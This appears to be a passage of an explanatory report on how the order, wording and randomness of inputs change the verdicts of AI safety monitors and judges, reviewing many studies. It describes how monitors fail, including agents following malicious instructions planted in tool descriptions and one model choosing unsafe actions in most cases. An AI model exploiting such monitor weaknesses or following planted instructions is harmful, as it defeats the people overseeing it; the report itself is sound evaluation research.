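Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested this explanation on a related task, multiple-choice questions about a passage. Across 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which was close to the accuracy with no passage. The gap was 6 to 7 percentage points for short passages and 21 to 25 for longer ones. A gate's policy and conversation are often longer still.

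Tests first ruled out two other explanations for the gap. If it came only from the models' familiarity with prompts that put the passage first, instruction tuning should widen it, but the gap was nearly the same with and without instruction tuning across nine pairs of models. Showing the models five worked examples in the unfamiliar order recovered only 3.1 points. Forgetting the options didn't explain the gap either, since the models could repeat them at least as accurately when the passage came last.

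The evidence for the causal mask was stronger. BERT and similar models, which have no such mask and let every token attend to every other, had a gap of 0.02 points. When the researchers put the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When they put the passage last and replaced the options' internal representations with those from the other order, accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. These interventions support a causal explanation because they changed accuracy in the predicted directions. They recovered only about half of the gap, though, so the mask may not fully explain it.

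Written reasoning helps because its tokens come after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it. In Ok and Lee's experiment, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar pattern in seven commercial models when they submitted each prompt twice in a row, so that tokens in the second copy could attend to the entire first copy. Without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly reduced it. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 combinations and hurt in one. The researchers expected this because reasoning often begins by restating the request.

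A gate that reasons before giving its verdict may therefore depend less on the order of its evidence than one that answers in a single token, although its longer output gives sampling and rounding more chances to change the verdict. The experiment on 98 proposals did not compare the two.

Position also affects how much influence a piece of text has on the output. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows that part of this effect exists before a model has learned anything. In an untrained model, each token roughly averages over itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the last token has taken in every token equally. After two layers, it averages over tokens that are themselves averages. The first token contributes to all of these averages, whereas a token halfway through contributes only to those in the second half. For a long text and H layers, the influence of a token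 at position x, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

If every token had equal influence, the value would be 1 everywhere. With two layers, the formula gives 2.3 for a token a tenth of the way through the text, 0.69 for one at the midpoint and 0.11 for one at nine tenths. More layers concentrate the influence further towards the start. Residual connections, which carry each token's own representation past a layer, also give the last token a large influence. Influence therefore follows a U-shaped curve and is lowest in the middle.

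Measurements on an untrained 24-layer model followed the predicted curve closely, with a rank correlation of 0.99. After training, the curve was still broadly U-shaped but had additional peaks, some at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury does not claim that influence in this sense measures how accurately a model uses a passage, or that training cannot overcome the pattern.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied trained models and also found that the causal mask favours early text and residual connections favour recent text. They add that some ways of encoding position also favour recent tokens. This is compatible with Chowdhury's finding that position encoding made no difference to the curve, because that finding applies to models before training. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the team's predictions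 were an average distance of 0.09 from the measured influence, compared with 0.62 for an earlier theory without residual connections.

The effect can also occur in short files. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports stable positional biases in four models that predicted the next word of short texts, and these biases persisted when the words were scrambled.

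Order can also change which part of the input an answer draws on. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports tests of a model that answers questions about images. When the question came after the image, blocking the answer's direct access to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. When the question came first, the same intervention had no detectable effect, but blocking the answer's access to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

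None of this predicts which verdict a gate will change. A shift in probability matters most when the alternatives are already close, and an experiment on agents is consistent with this. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) had models choose among two safe and two unsafe actions, then rearranged the options. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost never chose an unsafe action, whether or not the options were rearranged. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of cases with the original order and 47% on average with the rearranged ones. The models were choosing their own actions, not judging another agent's, but the result shows that position effects can be large in one recent model and nearly absent in others.

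### How a hash seed changes the order

Sometimes nobody chooses the order. Bounite and Iklassov found an example in Agent Security Bench, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's description. The benchmark's Python code collects the names of an agent's tools in a set, a type of collection without a fixed order. When Python turns a set into a list, the order depends on hashes, which are numbers computed from the names and a value called the hash seed. According to Python's *Command line and environment*, Python picks a random seed each time a program starts unless the user sets one. The same agent can therefore see the same tools in a different order after a restart.

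The researchers ran seven agents on 400 cases, on servers that gave identical results for identical input. Repeating a run with the same hash seed changed no outcome. With a different hash seed, Llama-3.1-8B's outcomes changed in 14.2% of cases on average and in up to 17%. The other six agents' averages ranged from 2.3% to 9.5%. These figures are for agents, not monitors, but the same kind of reordering causes the variation.

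To check that the tool order was responsible, the researchers compared 20,770 pairs of runs on the same case with different hash seeds. In 5,439 pairs the tools appeared in the same order, and the outcome never differed. All 1,313 changes occurred among the other 15,331 pairs. On InjecAgent, a similar benchmark whose tool lists have a fixed order, changing the hash seed altered none of 397 outcomes.

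Fixing the order makes the results repeatable, but they still depend on which order the developer chooses. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 48.2% of cases when the tool list was sorted by name and in 29.5% when that list was reversed. The benchmark's naming style happened to put every malicious tool first in the sorted list, and some agents tend to choose the first tool listed.

The hash seed is easy to confuse with the sampling seed, which does not affect the input. The hash seed can change the input before the model receives it, so it can alter a verdict even at temperature zero. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the seed for random number generators is 0 by default, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*. An evaluator who leaves both settings alone therefore fixes the sampling seed but lets the hash seed vary. If the test software takes any order from a set,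 recording only "seed 0" does not guarantee that two runs gave the model the same text.

On hosted models, Bounite and Iklassov could not separate any effect of the hash seed from the variation between repeated runs. Two runs with the same hash seed differed on 13.8% of outcomes for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effect of evidence order on the gates was still measurable through hosted services, because Gemini 3.8 Flash changed only one of 98 decisions when it judged the same file twice.

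## Different verdicts when the policy is rearranged or reworded

The shop's refund policy states the 30-day limit first and the exception for faulty goods second. A new manager might put the exception first or substitute synonyms without wanting any decision to change. She might also relax the rule, which should change some decisions. A good gate's verdicts change when the rules do, but not when only the wording or order does. An evaluator has to test both kinds of rewrite, because a gate that ignored the policy would pass a test that only reworded or reordered it.

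### Rewriting the policy for fixed trajectories

Weng and colleagues ran both tests on models that classified finished agent trajectories as safe or unsafe. They took 300 trajectories from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, two collections of agent records with human safety labels. Their policy listed six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorisation. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 trajectories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 200 to 300 each. GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, judged 200.

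A separate model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning: switching between active and passive voice, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. For example, one original clause forbids the agent to share private information without verified authorisation. In the exception-first version, sharing is acceptable with verified authorisation and a violation without it.

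Three people then compared 500 rewrites with the originals on six points: the strength of the obligation, the behaviour it covers, the exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default when the facts are uncertain, and how serious a risk must be. A rewrite passed as equivalent only if all three found every point unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to preserve the meaning, 97% passed at the first attempt, and the team regenerated the others until they passed. Only 30% passed among two further kinds of rewrite that deliberately shifted the meaning a little, for example by weakening an obligation.

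The published examples may not fully preserve the policy's meaning. The original clause makes authorisation necessary for sharing, but the version that puts the exception first makes it sufficient, which could permit an authorised disclosure that another rule forbids. The synonym example replaces "authorization" with "consent", but a manager can authorise a disclosure to which the customer never consented. A judge that changes its verdict on these versions may therefore be responding to a real difference in meaning.

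### Flips above the repeat floor

Each judge assessed every trajectory once under each rewrite, in addition to the three identical runs that give the repeat floor. The last four columns show the excess flip rate in percentage points.

| Judge | Repeat floor | Active or passive voice | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
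| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The combined excess is statistically significant for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, but not for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.6-sol shows no excess. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. Weng and colleagues give DeepSeek's 9.1 points as the maximum for any equivalent rewrite, but Gemini's 10.4 points for a change of voice is higher.

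GPT-5.4-mini's results show why the floor has to be subtracted. Its raw flip rate, the floor plus the excess, is 7.9%, almost twice Claude Haiku's 4.3% and close to DeepSeek's 8.5% and Gemini's 8.7%. Weng and colleagues write that it would look the least stable of all without the correction, but on these averages its raw rate is only the third highest. Most of its flips happen even when the policy stays the same, so more careful drafting would do little to prevent them. A customer is no better off when a refund depends on chance rather than wording, but the shop would need a different remedy.

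GPT-5.4-mini's excess was 3.2 points on ASSEBench, which is significant, and −2.9 points on R-Judge. The two largely cancel out in the average, so the non-significant average does not mean that wording has no effect on the model's verdicts.

Negative values can arise because the study measured the floor only under the original policy. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran each of two wordings twice, which gives a floor for both. If a gate blocks an action with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the flip rate between wordings minus the average of the two floors is

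p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

This value is never negative. When a new wording raises the chance that the gate blocks the kettle refund from 0.7 to 0.9, the excess is 0.04, whereas subtracting only the original floor gave −0.08. The excess is therefore only 4 percentage points, although the chance of a block has risen by 20. If the gate went from always allowing the refund to always blocking it, the excess would be the full 100 points. The measure thus tends to understate how sensitive a noisy judge is to wording.

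Bellibatlu and colleagues observed this on related tasks such as fact-checking. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly, agreement between identical fact-checking runs fell from 100% to 91%. The apparent effect of rewording shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0, even though agreement between the two wordings had also fallen. They don't interpret results when identical runs agree less than 90% of the time. All five judges in the policy study meet that threshold, so the distortion there is probably modest, but it favours the two OpenAI models, which have the highest floors.

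### The same judges on other occasions

Weng and colleagues later repeated the test, then ran it on 150 longer trajectories from a third benchmark, ATBench, and then with a second policy built around ASSEBench's risk categories. The table shows the combined excess for the three equivalent rewrites, with the repeat floor in brackets.

| Judge | First test | Later date | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
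| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 (6.8%) | 1.9 (6.5%) | −0.9 (5.2%) | 6.1 (8.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 (0.7%) | 2.8 (2.3%) | 1.9 (1.4%) | 0.5 (7.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 (5.0%) | 4.0 (3.7%) | 3.0 (1.9%) | 4.3 (4.9%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 (1.1%) | 3.2 (4.8%) | 1.7 (1.4%) | 1.9 (3.1%) |

Under the second policy, GPT-5.4-mini goes from the least sensitive of the four judges to the most sensitive, and Claude Haiku becomes the least sensitive. Claude Haiku's floor also rises from 0.7% to 7.6%, so the amount of random variation depends on the policy too. An operator who picked a judge based on the first column could pick the wrong one for a different policy.

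Between two tests that differed only in date, Gemini's excess for a change of voice fell from 10.4 points to 2.1, and its floor rose from 1.1% to 4.8%. Weng and colleagues note that providers may have updated their models in between. The effect of moving exceptions on DeepSeek was more consistent, at 9.1, 9.5, 4.1 and 7.2 points in the four tests, and is the best-supported effect of rewording in the study.

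Real policies, such as Anthropic's, can be much longer than the six-rule policy in the original test, and Weng and colleagues say their results may not extend to policies with hundreds of clauses.

### Deliberately laxer policies

To test whether judges respond to real changes in the policy, the team wrote a strict and a lenient version. The strict version included phrases such as "no exceptions" and an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version included an instruction to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. On 200 ASSEBench trajectories, switching from strict to lenient flipped 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, 35% of Gemini's, 59% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 70.5% of DeepSeek's. Of the 516 flips, 515 went from unsafe to safe.

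For every judge that Weng and colleagues tested, the lenient policy flipped at least four times as many verdicts as the average equivalent rewrite, even before subtracting the floor. The judges therefore respond much more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording, although most respond to both. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart.

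However, judges that respond strongly to a change of policy are not always right to do so. ASSEBench has two human labels for each trajectory, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one, and the study calls a case clear when the two labels agree. If the study's policies resemble those standards, a laxer policy should not change the verdict on a clear case. But the four smaller judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of clear cases, only 3 to 20 percentage points less than on ambiguous ones. Either the study's two policies differ more than the benchmark's two standards do, or the judges overreact to being told to be strict or lenient.

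Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that the test also covers only one simple kind of change. They tested 13 judges on requests to chatbots, using policies that departed from common ideas of safety, for example by no longer treating sexual content as unsafe. The judges mostly applied their own standard instead. A gate that becomes more permissive when told to be lenient may therefore still fail to apply a shop's unusual rules.

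Irrelevant text in a policy can also change verdicts the way a change in strictness would. When the team added version numbers and notes about review committees, 43 verdicts flipped across the four smaller judges, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. The team did not subtract the flips expected from chance here, but chance alone would produce about as many in each direction. Many companies routinely put version numbers in their policies.

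### Does moving an exception change its emphasis?

One objection to the main result is that an exception's position affects its emphasis. A manager who puts the exception for faulty goods first in the refund policy may want staff to check for faults before they check the date. On this view, a judge whose verdict changes with the order is reading the policy as a person would.

Weng and colleagues reply that they treat a policy as a decision rule. In their view, moving an exception does not change its force, scope or conditions, clause order does not imply priority, and a judge should apply the whole policy however its parts are ordered. They accept that the move may make an obligation more salient, but they consider sensitivity to salience the fault that the test should detect. The reply is convincing for an operator who has decided that clause order has no meaning, but it does not cover policies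 in which the first applicable rule overrides the rest.

Gemini reacted significantly to both of the other kinds of rewrite, the change of voice and the synonyms, and Claude Haiku reacted significantly to the change of voice. DeepSeek's excess was 1.2 points for voice and 0.6 points for synonyms, neither distinguishable from zero. So if moving an exception does change the policy, the first test contains little evidence that DeepSeek reacts to wording alone.

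One of DeepSeek's flips is hard to explain by emphasis alone. An agent had republished material from a public-health website, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also answered "safe" in all three runs with the original policy and after the change of voice, but "unsafe" after the synonym changes and after the exceptions were moved. When the exceptions were moved, DeepSeek explained its verdict by treating the republication as sharing private or confidential information without authorisation. A prominent clause about authorisation might lead a judge to look for authorisation, but it would not explain why the judge treated a public web page as private.

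### The composite score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × E + 0.3 × W + 0.3 × U)

E is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to 0. W is the share of flips that go in the wrong direction when the policy becomes more lenient. U is the share of all flips, across the five kinds of rewrite, that are "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite.

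GPT-5.6-sol has no excess flips and no flips in the wrong direction, but its U is 31%. Its score is therefore 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.54, which the study labels "fragile". GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, or "moderate", despite having more excess flips.

U does not subtract the repeat floor. Three of the five kinds of rewrite are equivalent, and about two thirds of the labelled cases that GPT-5.6-sol judged are clear. If rewriting had no effect and all flips were random and evenly spread, 3/5 × 2/3, or 40%, of the model's flips would count as "unreasonable", which is more than the 31% observed. DeepSeek's 43%, the highest value in the study, is barely above what chance would give. Random flips probably fall more often on ambiguous cases, which would lower the expected share. Some of the observed flips may therefore be real effects of wording, but U cannot distinguish them from random flips.

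U is a share of flips, not of verdicts, so a very stable judge can also score badly. A judge that flipped only twice in the whole test, once on a clear case after an equivalent rewrite, would have a U of 50% and a score of about 0.25, or "unreliable". More flips on ambiguous cases would raise its score.

The multiplier of 5 is arbitrary too. The team chose it so that the worst result would be near zero, and reported that judges differ by a factor of more than 20, from 0.70 to 0.03. With a multiplier of 1, those two scores would be 0.94 and 0.81, and all five judges would qualify as "robust". Gemini received the 0.03, with every unreadable output after an equivalent rewrite counted as a flip. It gave 153 such outputs in 735 comparisons, and its score is 0.41 without them. The multiplier does not affect the order of the judges, but the order does change with the second policy, where DeepSeek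 rises from 0.28 to 0.66 and overtakes GPT-5.4-mini.

The separate measurements are more informative than the score. On clear cases alone, the excess for equivalent rewrites was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini among readable outputs. All four results were statistically significant. Because these figures subtract the floor, they are much better evidence than U that rewording can flip a verdict that people agree on. Weng and colleagues propose publishing such components in a Judge Card, together with the model version, date, policy, temperature, output format, number of identical runs and treatment of unreadable outputs.

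### Twelve wordings of one judge prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) shows that flipped verdicts may not cancel out in a benchmark's overall result. It studied a related task, deciding whether a chat model's response to a harmful request was itself harmful. Six models each answered 400 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the saved answers with twelve prompts. Half the prompts asked for a claim-by-claim analysis and half for an overall assessment. Within each half, some gave the judge an expert persona and others used neutral language. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all twelve prompts used the same definition of harm.

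For answers by DeepSeek V3, the measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. With the type of analysis and the framing held constant, changes in wording shifted the rate by up to 20.1 points. A prompt beginning "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" gave a rate of 21.1%, while one beginning "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level" gave 35.1%. Zhang suggests that some phrasings make the judge stricter, but the experiment does not identify which words are responsible.

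Zhang ran each prompt once at temperature zero, so the study has no repeat floor, meaning the rate at which identical runs disagree. If that floor were 7%, slightly above the highest in the first policy test, two identical runs would disagree on roughly 28 of 400 answers. Most of those flips would cancel out, and the harmful rate would typically move by about 1.3 points. Across twelve identical runs, the highest and lowest rates would be about 3 points apart. Noise of that size could explain the 2.1-point range for GPT-4.1's answers and much of the 4.2-point range for MiniMax M2's, but not the 24.2-point range for DeepSeek V3's. The lack of repeat runs matters more for individual answers, where the study cannot separate the effect of wording from chance.

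The large differences come mainly from copyright requests. Across all six models, the harmful rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the six-model average varied. People can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The experiment had no human labels, so it cannot show which wording gave the most accurate rate.

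The wording also changed some comparisons between the models. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe with every prompt, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt. A company that used one judge prompt to choose between those two might have chosen differently with another.

### Seven templates for guard models

Guard models usually come with their own prompt template, which an operator may replace. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guards on the same 1,445 chat prompts in seven templates, six taken from different guard models and one generic. It measured how accurately the guards separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

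| Guard model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma did worst with the generic template and best with one designed for PromptGuard, another guard. Its own template gave 63.2%. Between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no readable verdict, so part of its variation may come from trouble with unfamiliar output formats. The templates also come from different developers and may define harm differently, in which case some changes in verdict would be appropriate.

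Young sees the narrow accuracy ranges of Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian as a sign that they recognise harm by meaning rather than by the form of the prompt. Accuracy cannot establish that, because opposite changes in verdict can cancel out. Young also ran each combination only once, at a temperature of 0.1, and random variation alone could produce ranges of about one point. Stable accuracy on chat prompts also does not carry over to agents, since Qwen3Guard missed nearly all the harmful tool calls in the test by Mou and colleagues.

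## Whether stronger models give more consistent verdicts

A shop whose gate gives inconsistent verdicts on refunds could rewrite its policy or pay for a stronger model. Whether a stronger model helps depends on what "stronger" means and which kind of consistency the shop needs. In the test by Bounite and Iklassov, the weakest gates changed far more decisions than the strongest when the evidence was reordered. But a gate with 375 billion parameters gave mixed verdicts on more proposals than one with 27 billion.

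### Four meanings of "stronger"

Researchers call a model stronger if it has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is a newer release, is more accurate, or reasons in writing before it answers. These properties often occur together, but there are many exceptions.

Larger models are not always more accurate judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest judge to 67.8% for the largest. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, it went from 77.9% to 76.9%. Between neighbouring sizes, accuracy rose significantly only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the datasets. They also compared four successive MiniMax releases, and none was significantly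 more accurate than the one before.

A judge's accuracy depends on the benchmark. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on several benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, came last on MT-Bench, behind GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024.

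Reasoning can matter more than size for a judge's accuracy. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on picking the correct one of two programs, repairs or software tests. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length, averaged 65.6% accuracy. Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times as large and was trained by Meta specifically for evaluation, averaged 56.4%.

### The argument from certainty

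The argument for buying a stronger model is that it is certain about more cases, and that a model does not change its verdict on a case it is certain about. If both are true, a stronger model changes fewer verdicts. A gate counts as certain about a case if its probability of blocking the action is close to 0 or 1. The shop's gate is uncertain about 20 of 100 proposals, which gives a flip rate of 8.4%. A gate that was just as uncertain, but about only 10 of them, would have a flip rate of 4.2%.

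A weaker model can give more consistent verdicts than a stronger one, but for a bad reason. For example, a monitor that only compares dates would always block a refund for a kettle requested on day 34, after the deadline. A better monitor would also take into account the exception for faulty goods, and might block the refund in only 70% of runs. A stronger model should be more consistent when the policy and the evidence settle the case, but its verdicts may vary more when they leave the case open.

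Norman and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this premise. They gave 17 of their judges identical input three to five times at temperature zero. On JudgeBench, the most repeatable judge was Qwen 3 8B, which gave the same verdict in 97.9% of pairs of runs, although it was among the three least accurate. The correlation between accuracy and repeatability was only 0.32 across all 17 judges, but it would be 0.60 without Qwen 3 8B, so among the other 16, the more accurate judges tended to be more repeatable. The test cannot measure certainty directly, because at temperature zero a judge that gives one verdict a probability of 60% may return it every time.

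When the input stays the same, a gate that strongly favors one verdict is consistent almost by definition. If it blocks an action with probability 0.99, two runs give different verdicts only about 2% of the time. But the favored verdict can change with the prompt's layout. If the gate blocks with probability 0.99 when the policy comes first and 0.01 when it comes last, it strongly favors one verdict in each layout, but two runs with different layouts give different verdicts about 98% of the time.

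In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested whether a judge is less likely to change its verdict when the answers are reordered if it is more certain of that verdict. Three Qwen3 judges and Llama-3.1-8B, run on the team's own GPUs, compared pairs of answers. No verdict changed when the judges compared 100 of the pairs again in the same order. When the team swapped the two answers, 19 to 47 verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

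The team then tried to predict these flips from the first verdict alone. One predictor was the gap between the logits of the two possible verdicts, which is large when the judge is nearly certain. The team scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flipping pair as more likely to flip than a randomly chosen stable one, so guessing scores 0.5. The gap scored 0.52 for Llama and 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74 for the Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It therefore predicted flips better in the larger Qwen3 models, but was not reliable for any of the judges.

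This may be partly because the judges wrote a short explanation first, so the final token could have a high probability even when the verdict was uncertain. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations just before the verdict did better than the logit gap for every judge, with scores of 0.62 to 0.85. The activations therefore contained information about sensitivity to order that the verdict's probability did not.

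### Stronger judges and swapped answers

Several experiments test the conclusion of the argument directly. They all concern judges that compare two answers, not monitors that assess an agent's actions.

On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. Across the eight judges in the two families, the correlation between accuracy and the flip rate was −0.957. Stronger judges were also more consistent when the prompt's wording changed.

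The correlation is limited evidence because the four MiniMax judges had nearly identical accuracy, so they add little more than a single point to the four Qwen3 judges. Among the MiniMax judges, the newest release, M2.7, had the highest flip rate. Some flips may also be due to chance, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.1 and there is no baseline flip rate from repeating identical prompts.

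A judge's accuracy also depends on how often swapping the order of a pair changes its verdict. When it does, one verdict is right and the other wrong, so accuracy on those pairs averages 50% over both orders. A judge that is right on 90% of the pairs where its verdict stays the same is right 86% of the time overall if it flips on 10% of pairs, and 78% if it flips on 30%.

Shaik and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3. On 534 pairs from JudgeBench, the flip rate was 50.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 31.5% for the 4-billion model and 37.3% for the 8-billion model. On 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench, the rates were 37.9%, 17.2% and 17.3%. The flip rate fell only between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which is also the only step at which Yang and colleagues found a robust gain in accuracy. A much larger model might still flip less often, but these results give no reason to expect flips to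 decline steadily with size.

Norman and colleagues tested the widest range of judges and included identical repeats. They label their repeatability score as a chance-corrected coefficient, but the values match plain agreement between pairs of runs. One minus that score therefore gives the repeat floor, the rate at which identical runs disagree. The table shows nine of the 17 judges on JudgeBench. Accuracy is Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the labels, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

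| Judge | Accuracy (kappa) | Repeat floor | Flip rate, answers swapped | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.29 | 2.1% | 36.7% | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.33 | 10.4% | 38.0% | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.37 | 13.2% | 19.6% | 6.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 10.9% | 18.1% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 6.7% | 10.5% | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 5.9% | 14.6% | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 7.1% | 8.5% | 1.4 |
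| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 2.2% | 2.0% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.88 | 2.6% | 2.2% | −0.4 |

For the two most accurate judges, swapping the order of the answers changed no more verdicts than repeating the same input. Across all 17 judges, accuracy had a correlation of −0.89 with the flip rate after a swap, far stronger than its correlation of 0.32 with repeatability. In this experiment, the more accurate judges depended much less on order, but they were only slightly and irregularly more consistent on identical input. Similarly, in Weng and colleagues' study of reworded policies, GPT-5.6-sol often changed its verdict on repeated input, but rewording the policy produced no additional changes.

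Newer releases also did better in this table. The excess was smaller for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-4.1, for GPT-5.4-mini than for GPT-4o-mini, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for Sonnet 4. On MT-Bench, however, the flip rate after a swap rose from 7.8% for GPT-4.1 to 11.4% for GPT-5.4. A team that upgrades because of one benchmark could therefore get less consistent verdicts on its own cases.

Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often there than on MT-Bench. This is probably because JudgeBench questions have a correct answer that these two models usually find, whereas people can reasonably disagree about the preferences in MT-Bench. The results fit the limited version of the first premise, that stronger models are more certain only when something determines the right answer. The kettle refund is closer to the MT-Bench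 cases, since people can reasonably disagree about it.

Norman and colleagues' main measure is position bias, which is how far the share of verdicts favouring the first answer is from 50%. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a low position bias can still be sensitive to order, because opposite preferences can cancel out. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but a flip rate of 18.1%, meaning that it changed that share of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. GPT-5.4-mini had a lower bias than GPT-5.4 (0.013 against 0.083) but a higher flip rate. Ties may also affect position bias. Without them it could not exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 is about equal to its flip rate of 18.9%.

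*CodeJudgeBench* measured each judge's accuracy with the correct item first and with it second. The gap reached 14 percentage points for some judges, so at least 14% of their verdicts changed with the order. The true share could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, had the smallest gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second position in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the correct item first when judging new programs, but with it second when judging repairs.

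A judge can also be accurate on average but sensitive to order. Across the three tasks, AceReason-Nemotron-14B was more accurate than Qwen3-14B, at 73.9% against 71.2%. In a stricter test, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one for the same problem. On programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded in only 29.9% of cases, compared with 37.2% for Qwen3-14B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that position bias explains AceReason's lower score, because one wrong comparison fails the whole case.

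### Nine frontier models under changes without content

Judges from the leading companies differ much less from one another than the models in those comparisons do. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine of them on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a chat reply was safe, or whether a text was toxic or written by an AI. Half the tasks required one of two verdicts, and the other half required a score from 1 to 5. A score counted as changed only if it moved by about two points or more.

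The study ran three tests that gave the model no new information about the case. It repeated the same prompt ten times, added a random 64-character string that the prompt told the model to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments about the case. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. "With reasoning" marks models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

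| Judge | Identical repeats | Random string | Arguments swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
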